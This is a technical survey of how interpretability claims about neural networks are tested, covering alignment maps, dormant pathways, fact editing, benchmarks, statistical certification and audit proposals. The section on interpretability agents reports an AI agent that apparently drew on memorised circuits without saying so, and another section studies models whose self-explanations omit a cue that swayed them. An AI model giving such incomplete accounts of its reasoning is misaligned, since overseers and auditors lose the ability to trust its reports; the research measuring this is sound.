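DAS trains the map $\phi$ to maximise the interchange score, which is how often the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions. A high score can therefore come from the map instead of the network. The no-schema SQL model passed on 59% of its examples in a test that did not require its answer to change. Networks can also pass stricter tests without the claimed mechanism.

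### Untrained networks that score 100%

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of alignment map. The simplest leaves the coordinates as they are, so the variable has to occupy particular neurons. A linear map rotates the coordinates, so the variable can lie along any direction. The most flexible is itself a neural network, built so that its input can always be recovered from its output.

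They applied these maps to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a name-completion task. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name belongs to the first or second person introduced. With the flexible map, untrained models of every size scored 100%, even though their weights are random and they cannot complete the sentences. The two smallest models never learned the task, and they scored lower after training than before. On a simpler task with yes-or-no answers, a small untrained network scored over 80%, where guessing would score 50%.

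A flexible map can achieve this in three steps.

1. Different inputs almost always produce different states, even in a random network. The map can therefore work out which input a state came from, calculate the algorithm's variable for that input and store it in one coordinate.
2. The remaining coordinates still identify the base input. After the swap, they sit beside a variable from a different input, a combination that never occurs in a normal run.
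3. Because the combination is new, the map can convert it into any unused state, including one from which the network gives the predicted answer.

The map calculates the variable and selects the answer. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer from some state. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under these and three other conditions, a perfect map exists for any algorithm. The theorem requires the network to solve the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained networks, whose scores are an experimental result.

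They describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the trained maps had a related weakness. These maps scored 100% on new sentences with familiar names, but low on sentences with names that had not occurred in training. The learned direction in the if-then experiment failed a similar check, since it did not carry over to a new pair of answer words. The model may well use that direction for the original pair, but not for choosing answers in general.

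Restricting the map makes passing the test more informative. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, so its score did not show whether the model had learned anything. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end.

The restriction also affects claims about where a variable is located. In the yes-or-no task, linear maps scored much lower in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests the variable had become harder to reach. But flexible maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers.

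A test with a linear map looks for variables stored along straight directions, so it can wrongly fail a network that stores them in another way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks store variables in other ways, but that nobody had yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model. This is a reason to try linear maps first, though they are not entirely safe. Sutter and colleagues sometimes got a score with a linear map that was higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

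### Many explanations that all pass

A network may also perform the task but pass the test for several incompatible algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Someone could compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the intermediate steps would differ.

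They first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that gave every answer correctly. They then looked for ways to interpret each sub-network's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per sub-network, or 45,543 in total. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map each one onto the intact network so that interchange interventions matched the algorithm's predictions every time. They found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

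There are so many interpretations partly because one neuron can be consistent with several gates. For example, a hypothetical neuron might add its two inputs.

| Inputs | Activation | Interpretation if the cut-off is 0.5 | Interpretation if the cut-off is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an AND gate with 1.5. An intervention can test these descriptions. If the neuron conveys only OR, replacing an activation of 1 with 2 should not change the answer. If it conveys only AND, replacing 1 with 0 should not change it. If both replacements change the answer, the neuron conveys the count, and both descriptions are incomplete.

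When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

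Some of these explanations are probably near-duplicates, because a valid circuit usually stays valid when an unnecessary connection is added. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove such cases, but Méloux and colleagues found that size did not single out one explanation either. The first search is also lenient, since it accepts any sub-network that works alone, even if the intact network does not rely on it. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they come from interventions on the intact network.

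Méloux and colleagues also discuss the view that an explanation does not have to be unique if the aim is to predict or control a network, since any explanation that achieves this is good enough. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Whether a rule needs a unique explanation depends on its content. If every explanation that passes includes reading the column name from the schema, an evaluator can accept the schema rule without knowing which explanation is right. But to accept a rule that requires one particular algorithm, the evaluator needs evidence against the others.

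Joshi and colleagues describe such evidence as identifying a class of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. They compare this to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference, and a new kind of intervention can likewise separate explanations that predict the same results for every earlier intervention. It is not clear how serious the problem is in language models, where nobody can list all the candidate explanations.

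### A patch through a dormant pathway

Even a single direction that works on new sentences can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also contains the number but doesn't affect the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it is always 0 in normal runs, but changing it would affect the output.

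To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the experimenter changes only the part of the state that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \bigl(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\bigr)\, v.$$

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Let $v$ be $(1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$, which points equally along the first two units. The two states differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and multiplying that by $v$ gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base state gives the patched state (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

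| What the patch replaces | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Combined direction of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

One unit differs between the two runs, but the output ignores it. Patching along the combined direction writes that difference into a second unit, which is normally 0, and gives the same output as patching the unit that actually carries the number. Replacing both units completely has no effect, because the output ignores the first and the second is 0 in both runs.

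Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first, and patched it between sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". They searched at the last token in both the layer 8 MLP, to which Wang and colleagues had assigned no significant role, and the residual stream after that layer, which contains the signal that the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Movers. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and how often the answer switched. A reduction of more than 100% reverses the average preference.

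| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

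In the MLP, the ignored part of the direction lies in the subspace that the output matrix maps to zero. This subspace has at least three quarters of the MLP's dimensions, so a search can easily find directions that are partly in it. In the residual stream, the ignored part is the one that has no effect on the Name Movers' queries. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the patching effect in the MLP but little of it in the residual stream. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, which suggests that the direction within it has no role in normal runs.

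Makelov and colleagues used new names and sentence templates in their test sentences, but this did not expose the problem. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger.

### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such directions illusions. They argue that a network's genuine representations will usually overlap with directions that later parts of the network ignore, because nothing in training prevents it, so a patch that depends on this overlap can still reveal something real about the network.

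They support this with the copying network, where the test for an illusion seems to reject even the third unit. That unit's direction is (0, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of the direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only this part changes the output from 1 to 1.8, while patching with the full direction changes it to 5. The genuine direction therefore loses 80% of its effect and would count as an illusion.

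This result depends on how the shorter vector is scaled. If the experimenter stretches it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit keeps its full effect. But the misleading direction then keeps its full effect too, because the output responds to only one direction in the hidden layer. Without the stretching, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. Neither version of the test correctly separates the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in their small example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles. The evidence from GPT-2 matters more, because such a rotation there would have to mix the activations of separate components.

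Wu and colleagues also find that evidence weak. The direction in the MLP switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own study of another language model, Alpaca, reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues argued that the logit difference is a better measure, because several components often send the same signal and one alone may not switch the answer. This direction would have passed a rule that required 40% of the logit difference but failed one that required the answer to change.

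The low rate of switched answers does not defend the method in general. Makelov and colleagues also searched the MLPs of GPT2-XL for directions that change recalled facts, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches did change answers, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

The disagreement is partly about what a successful patch is supposed to show. A dormant pathway can be useful for controlling the output, but a rule about how a model normally reaches its answer needs evidence that the model normally uses that pathway. Patching the whole MLP activation gives good reason to doubt that this MLP normally supplies the position of the name. The MLP could contain two signals that usually cancel out, with the learned direction isolating one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider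 this possible but unlikely, because they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two components that exchange information.

### A test of a claim known to be false

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this dispute by testing a claim that nobody believes. The claim is that a model chooses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B handles normal English agreement well, so it should fail any sound test of this rule.

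The alignment map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the state and then applies a linear transformation to the first two coordinates, and the patch replaces one of the resulting coordinates. With this map, patches from sentences with feminine subjects strongly favoured plural verbs. Plain rotations also had some effect, but it was less consistent.

To see how the map achieved this, the researchers moved states within the two-dimensional space it had found and recorded how the output changed. The subject's gender varied along one diagonal and the verb's number along the other. The map had connected two directions that the model does not normally connect. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on the genuine rule that a verb agrees with its subject in number. In that map's space, the states of singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions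 that produced singular and plural verbs.

This can happen even when the model uses both directions. For example, gender can determine whether the next pronoun is "he" or "she". Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the dormant pathway as a special case of a wider problem, which Wu and colleagues' defence of ignored directions does not resolve. They also prove that a linear map of this kind must exist if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

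Their other main example is a claim that researchers had taken seriously, that a model might add two-digit numbers by computing a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so patching the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81. Rotations could not find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map did.

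Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional part of the state that the map had found. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. If the digits are random, 45% of two-digit sums need a carry, so losing the variable should have caused many more errors. The model might have compensated for the removal or might store the carry in another form. The researchers also trained maps that used the same signal to add or subtract numbers other than 10, which the proposed algorithm does not do. These results suggest that the successful patch had not found the variable the model uses.

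### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers also treat successful edits to a model as evidence about its mechanism. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where language models recall facts, and identified MLPs in the middle layers. They also introduced ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the output matrix $W$ of one MLP:

$$W' = W + a b^{\top}.$$

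The edit adds a fixed vector $a$ to the MLP's output, scaled by how strongly the activation points along $b$. The researchers choose the two vectors so that, for example, an activation representing the Eiffel Tower leads to "Rome" while other activations change as little as possible.

If the edit works because it overwrites a stored fact, it should work best where causal tracing locates the fact. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that it barely matters whether the edit is made there. Edits also succeeded in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored.

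Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on dormant pathways. Like a ROME edit, patching along one direction adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by the activation, so the two can have almost the same effect. They converted ROME edits in GPT2-XL into such patches, which often approximated the original edits well. They then removed the part of each direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores. On a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer, every score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore give the model a new pathway to "Rome" without changing where it retrieves "Paris".

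Given Hase and colleagues' finding, a successful edit in a layer does not show that the model stored the fact there, and causal tracing does not reliably predict where an edit will work. The finding does not show that the tracing results were wrong, because tracing measures which states can restore the original answer, while editing measures where changing the weights can produce a new one. The model could rely on the middle layers to recall a fact in normal runs, and an edit elsewhere could still easily override it.

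Testing related facts can help show whether an edit overwrote a fact or only gave the model another way to produce one answer. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which editing a single fact often failed to change others that should follow from it. This result is consistent with many edits changing only the answer they target, but a model could also store the related facts separately.

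### Models with a known circuit

The disputes over GPT-2 and Llama are hard to settle because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Gupta and colleagues (2024) address this with InterpBench, a set of models trained to implement circuits the researchers specified. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to the name-completion task. They train a model with a known circuit and check whether a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

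For ordinary models, *MIB* has to use indirect measures. It builds circuits from the connections that a method ranks highest, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the network, so that the method isn't judged by a single circuit size. It then calculates the faithfulness of each circuit. One measure scores circuits by how well they perform the task, and the other by how closely they match the full model, including components that make its performance worse.

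Mueller and colleagues find that attribution methods and mask optimisation locate circuits best. Harrasse and colleagues used attribution on the SQL models, while mask optimisation learns which connections to keep. In a separate part of the benchmark, methods have to find variables such as the carry in addition. DAS does best there, while features from sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe a state as a combination of a few features, do no better than individual neurons.

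These rankings help researchers choose a method, but they do not show how often the best method finds the true mechanism. In the variable-finding part, the score measures whether interventions have the predicted effects, which is what DAS trains its map to achieve. DAS therefore ranks first partly because of how the methods are scored. *Parasite Features*, which takes its carry variable from this benchmark, reports that the more flexible map raised the interchange score without finding a part of the state that addition needed. Mueller and colleagues do keep a private test set with new names and objects for the name-completion task, which guards against maps that only memorise names.

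The model with the known circuit is a better check because the connections a method reports can be checked against it, but it covers only one task and a circuit that the researchers chose. A method that recovers this circuit may do worse on a model whose mechanism developed in ordinary training, where backup components and overlapping routes are common. Known circuits also mainly test whether a method can find a mechanism that exists. Untrained networks and deliberately false rules, such as the one linking gender to verb number, test for false positives.

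## From intervention scores to a pass or fail verdict

A test that recovers known circuits and rejects false rules still gives only a score from a limited number of runs. Before using that score to pass or fail a claim, an evaluator has to state which inputs and interventions it covers, how far it could be off by chance, and what a model without the mechanism would score.

### How many runs a pass rate needs

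Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a patching score as an estimate of an average. The evaluator declares a distribution of inputs, $\mathcal{D}$, and a distribution of interventions, $\Pi$, and gives each run a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The target is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

If $Y$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, $\theta$ is the pass rate the model would have over the whole declared population. Suppose the evaluator draws runs at random and fixes their number $n$ in advance. To estimate $\theta$ to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough that

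$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 runs (3.69/0.005). With 100 runs, the margin is about 14 points, so the schema model's pass rate of 76% could be anywhere from 62% to 90%, and the no-schema model's 59% could be from 45% to 73%.

The formula allows for the worst possible spread of scores, so these ranges are wider than necessary. Exact binomial intervals, which Asiaee also permits for pass/fail scores, are about 66% to 84% and 49% to 69%. They still overlap slightly, but that does not mean the models could easily be equal.

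A paired comparison is a better way to answer that question, because both models were tested on the same 100 prompt pairs. If the no-schema model passed only examples that the schema model also passed, the two would disagree on 17 examples, and an approximate 95% interval for the difference would be 17 ± 7 points. If their passes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 45 examples, and the interval would be 17 ± 13 points. Pairing helps when the same prompts are easy or hard for both models, because that shared variation cancels out. An evaluator should therefore publish the totals along with how many examples only one model passed, counted separately for each model.

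None of these intervals accounts for a different mix of prompts. Habibi and colleagues weighted five types of replacement equally. On the two synonym types alone, the pass rates were 67.5% and 35%, so declaring a different population would change the result even with a very large sample.

### Stopping early and picking the best result

An evaluator who checks the results after every batch and stops once the interval clears the threshold runs a higher risk of error than the sample-size formula allows for, because each check is another chance to be misled. With five separate batches, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value can be as high as 23%. Successive checks on a growing sample share data, so the risk rises more slowly, but it still exceeds 5%.

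Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals constructed so that, with 95% probability, every one of them contains the true value. The simplest version spreads the permitted error over every possible stopping point, using $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ in place of $\delta$ after $n$ runs. This widens the margin after 738 runs from 5 points to about 11, but the evaluator may stop at any time.

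A second version narrows faster when the scores vary little. For each candidate value $m$ of the average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t-m)\bigr).$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore rule out any $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20 units.

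Asiaee tried both versions on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Restoring 13 of the circuit's heads gave an average recovery of 97.2%. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 90% after 102 runs, while the simpler method needed 1,875. Restoring only the three Name Movers gave an average recovery of 96.4%, and the betting method certified the same 90% minimum after 110 runs.

The certificate for three heads is precise, but it does not show that the model depends on them, because the backup heads can take over their function. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes the estimate reliable but cannot show that the chosen score captures the mechanism.

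A certificate also applies only to the declared interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee cut one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and compared the reduced network with the original. Each test replaced some of the remaining units' values with values from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, the two networks agreed in 99% of tests, and 64 runs were enough to certify 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, they agreed in only 69% of tests. A report that the reduced network "preserves the computation" would be incomplete without the replacement probability.

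Choosing the best of many results requires another correction. An evaluator who scans $K$ layers and reports the highest-scoring one can apply a Bonferroni correction by dividing $\delta$ by $K$. For four layers, a margin of 5 points then requires 1,016 runs instead of 738. This correction is not enough for the SQL test, where the recovery rule takes the best layer separately for each example. If an irrelevant patch had a 10% chance of reaching the threshold at any one layer, independently of the others, the best of four layers would reach it 34% of the time. More runs would only estimate that 34% more accurately, so the control should also be scored at its best layer for each example.

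An evaluator may also want to concentrate on prompts where failures seem likely. Asiaee allows this if each result is weighted to correct for how often the evaluator chose that kind of test. If synonym pairs make up 40% of the declared population but 80% of the runs, each counts half as much as usual, and each scramble counts three times as much. This keeps the estimate unbiased but does not always reduce the number of runs needed. In a case close to the threshold, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 runs, and sampling that adapted to past failures needed 3,800.

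### Does a self-explanation use the real cause?

A precisely measured effect can still have nothing to do with the variable in the claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines this problem using models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models mentioned the cue in only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations.

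The text of an explanation cannot show whether the model used the cue while writing it. The model could have invented a justification from the answer alone, or the cue could have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for evidence inside the model at three levels, each with a control for a different alternative explanation.

| Level | Favourable result | Alternative explanation | Control |
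|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few components carry most of the cue's effect | These components matter for any text | Random components of the same kind in the same layers |
| Transport | States copied from the answering run change the explanation run | Any foreign state would change it | States from a run with a different cue |
| Recoverability | A direction in the residual stream identifies the cue, and editing it has an effect | The model does not use the cue there, and other edits would work too | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

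The evidence for the claim is the effect that remains after subtracting the control's effect:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{cue intervention}) - \Delta(\text{control intervention}).$$

At the attribution level, the strongest components in Qwen3-1.7B had 2.42 times the effect of random ones on one set of questions. On an independent set, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread.

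Almost all of the transport effect came from inserting any state at all. Copying states from the answering run moved the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself, and copying states from a run with a different cue moved them by 0.189. An earlier version of the experiment was misleading because it deleted the cue, which shifted the positions of all later words. When a neutral sentence of equal length replaced the cue, the difference between the two sources was indistinguishable from zero.

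To test recoverability, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that reconstructed differences between cues almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97 on new questions. Erasing the cue's direction had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where it moved the explanation by 0.0028. This was clearly more than the effect of a random direction that matched the typical spread of the activations. However, directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the 0.0028. If they reproduced 70%, about 0.0008 would remain as evidence for the cue, less than a thousandth of the effect of changing the cue itself. An evaluator who used only the random direction as a control would have accepted the result.

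To pass, a model had to show a cue effect clearly different from zero, and the control had to reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of a 95% interval. None of the three models passed. The control's effect also had to stay within 0.10 of zero. Every model met this condition, but it was a very weak test because the largest cue effect was only 0.0028.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass when the experimenter replaced the cue's component instead of erasing it, but the pass may reflect the size of the edit. The cue edit was nearly three times as large as the scrambled-label edit and about twelve times as large as the random one. Edits can differ in size even when every direction has length 1. For example, erasing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 1) changes it by 3, while erasing (0, 1) changes it by 1. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed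 with the answer under discussion, so even edits of equal size would not have isolated which option the cue named.

Results from the same model show why an evaluator needs fresh test data. Erasing the cue's direction had a clear positive effect on the questions used to choose the design, but its effect on the final test questions was indistinguishable from zero.

Eftekharizadeh interprets a failure only as "not established". The model could still use the cue through a route the test did not cover, so a failed rule is not automatically evidence for its opposite.

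### Errors from fast approximations

Researchers searching a large model for important components often cannot afford to patch each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from gradients instead. If $M$ is the output score, $\delta$ the change a patch would make to an activation and $\nabla M$ the gradient, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M \cdot \delta.$$

This estimate is accurate only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the score is the square of an activation, and a patch raises that activation from 1 to 2. The score rises from 1 to 4, a true effect of 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2.

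*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared such estimates with real patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, it was 18%. One head in the known circuit ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate, so a search that kept the top 20 would have missed it.

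They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They correct for it with a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ describes how the gradient changes. In the squared-activation example, this term is 1, bringing the estimate to the correct value of 3. On GPT-2's name-completion task, one correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five small steps reduced it to 3%. A single correction can overshoot when the change is large. In Pythia-410M, one correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%.

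A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang propose screening every component with the fast method and correcting only those with a high ratio of correction to estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. The method is therefore useful for search, but it missed the other 11%. If a rule names its component in advance, the evaluator doesn't need to search and can run the actual patch.

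### Variation between runs and between analysts

Repeating a search can also produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated a gradient-based search called EAP-IG and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. They divided the number of connections two circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.89 for name completion in GPT-2 small and 0.64 for a number-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 94 connections at the first value and 78 at the second.

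Changing the analyst's settings can have a much larger effect. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit searches on GPT-2's name-completion task with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter and how many components take part. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in late layers.

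Holding the random seed constant left the disagreement at 73%, so random sampling of the prompts was not the main problem. Holding the evaluation metric constant reduced it to 59%. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, the statements differed 27% of the time. Random circuits differed 38% of the time in the same comparison, so the searches found some real structure.

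These percentages depend on treating every published setting as equally defensible. The sample was also uneven, since one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the surviving circuits. But when an evaluator reports only one combination, readers can't tell whether a reasonable alternative would have reversed the verdict. Agreement is not enough either, because in Mahale's study, circuits with at least 5,000 connections always produced the same statement, and random circuits of that size were just as consistent.

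### AI agents that run the tests

An AI agent could repeat a test under many settings and report all the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines a related use, in which Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) works out what each component of a known circuit does. The agent could call activation patching, the logit lens and attention maps, and write new prompts to test its ideas. It made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then compared the agent's descriptions with those that human researchers had published for six circuits.

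The agent's descriptions were often close to the published ones, but it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results to interpret in one pass. The comparison was also seriously flawed, because Claude could list the name-completion circuit's heads and their roles from memory when the researchers asked about it directly. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis.

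To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed shuffled outputs in with the real tool outputs. Its accuracy barely fell until more than 70% of the outputs were shuffled, then dropped sharply. The agent therefore did not rely on memory alone, but its good results at lower noise levels could reflect either memory or skill at reading noisy data. Newer models may design better experiments, but they may also have been trained on more published circuits, so this ambiguity will not disappear as models improve.

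The researchers also tried a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored each grouping of heads by whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On GPT-2's name-completion task, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random ones averaged −0.28. The agent's score varied considerably between runs, so reporting only its best run would have overstated its performance.

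Checking a written rule is easier to automate than describing a component, because the evaluator can fix the prompts, the patch and the threshold before the agent starts. An agent that chooses its own experiments can run thousands and stop at a favourable result, so its complete log should be part of the evidence. The evaluator could also have the agent check the rule on some models that lack the mechanism, without telling it which ones.

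### Proposals for disclosure and audit

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) summarises the gap between a score and a causal claim as "validation is not identification". A large patching effect counts as validation, but identification requires reasons to think that the effect came from the proposed mechanism. For activation patching, the paper lists three assumptions: the chosen components cover all the relevant pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the output measure captures the behaviour in question.

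Under their proposed norm, authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or challenge each core assumption, and explain what would change if one failed. None of the ten papers whose main text they examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a larger sample of 30 papers, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details for these, so they could have missed such a section in the main text. The coders judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 used a performance measure in place of an argument for the causal claim, depending on how disagreements were resolved.

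Joshi and colleagues ask for a similar but more formal statement of the exact quantity a study estimates, the interventions it allows, and the explanations its evidence cannot distinguish. For the SQL recovery rule, those explanations would include both a proper schema lookup and a general tendency to repeat words from the prompt, so listing them would have revealed the rule's weakness before anyone ran the test.

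Nanda and colleagues defended a pragmatic view in 2025, arguing that researchers should choose practical tasks that stand in for their real goal and judge a method by its success on them, whether or not it finds the true mechanism. This is reasonable when the stand-in task closely resembles the intended use. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail elsewhere. A rule about how a model computes its answer is a wider claim of this kind, so testing it still requires controls, even under the pragmatic view.

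Disclosure helps only if someone checks it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same network behaviour. A third paper later found both partly correct, but the first two had used methods that made their results impossible to compare directly. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform that collects replications, negative results and criticism, and records which experiments each claim depends on. Reviewers would gradually use these lessons to set minimum standards, such as testing every method on random networks and on several kinds of prompts. Lan and colleagues also warn that a completed checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

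Regulators may soon need such standards. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and Mahale proposes that a circuit-based statement should count as evidence only if at least 80% to 95% of defensible analyses agree on it. The most common statement in the GPT-2 study reached 41%. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) sets out eight requirements, under which experts in the field where the model is used would define the safety properties and auditors would locate and validate the relevant circuits. According to the paper, current methods cannot meet two of these requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them into the experts' terms with an estimate of how much the explanation covers.

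Limited access to a model's internals is a separate obstacle. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that some laws rely on more knowledge of those internals than independent verifiers can obtain. Internal evidence must also come from the case being audited. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests whether AI-written audit reports rely on internal evidence from a different case. Readable tool output could make this mistake hard to notice.

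### The case for pass or fail

Despite these problems, a simple verdict has advantages over a long description of a circuit. Anyone with the model, the prompts and the threshold can reproduce it, and a regulator can compare two models without knowing what an attention head is. A threshold fixed in advance also limits how far researchers can reinterpret a disappointing result. Eftekharizadeh's strict criteria also gave a pass or fail verdict, and they prevented a nearly perfect $R^2$ from counting as evidence of use.

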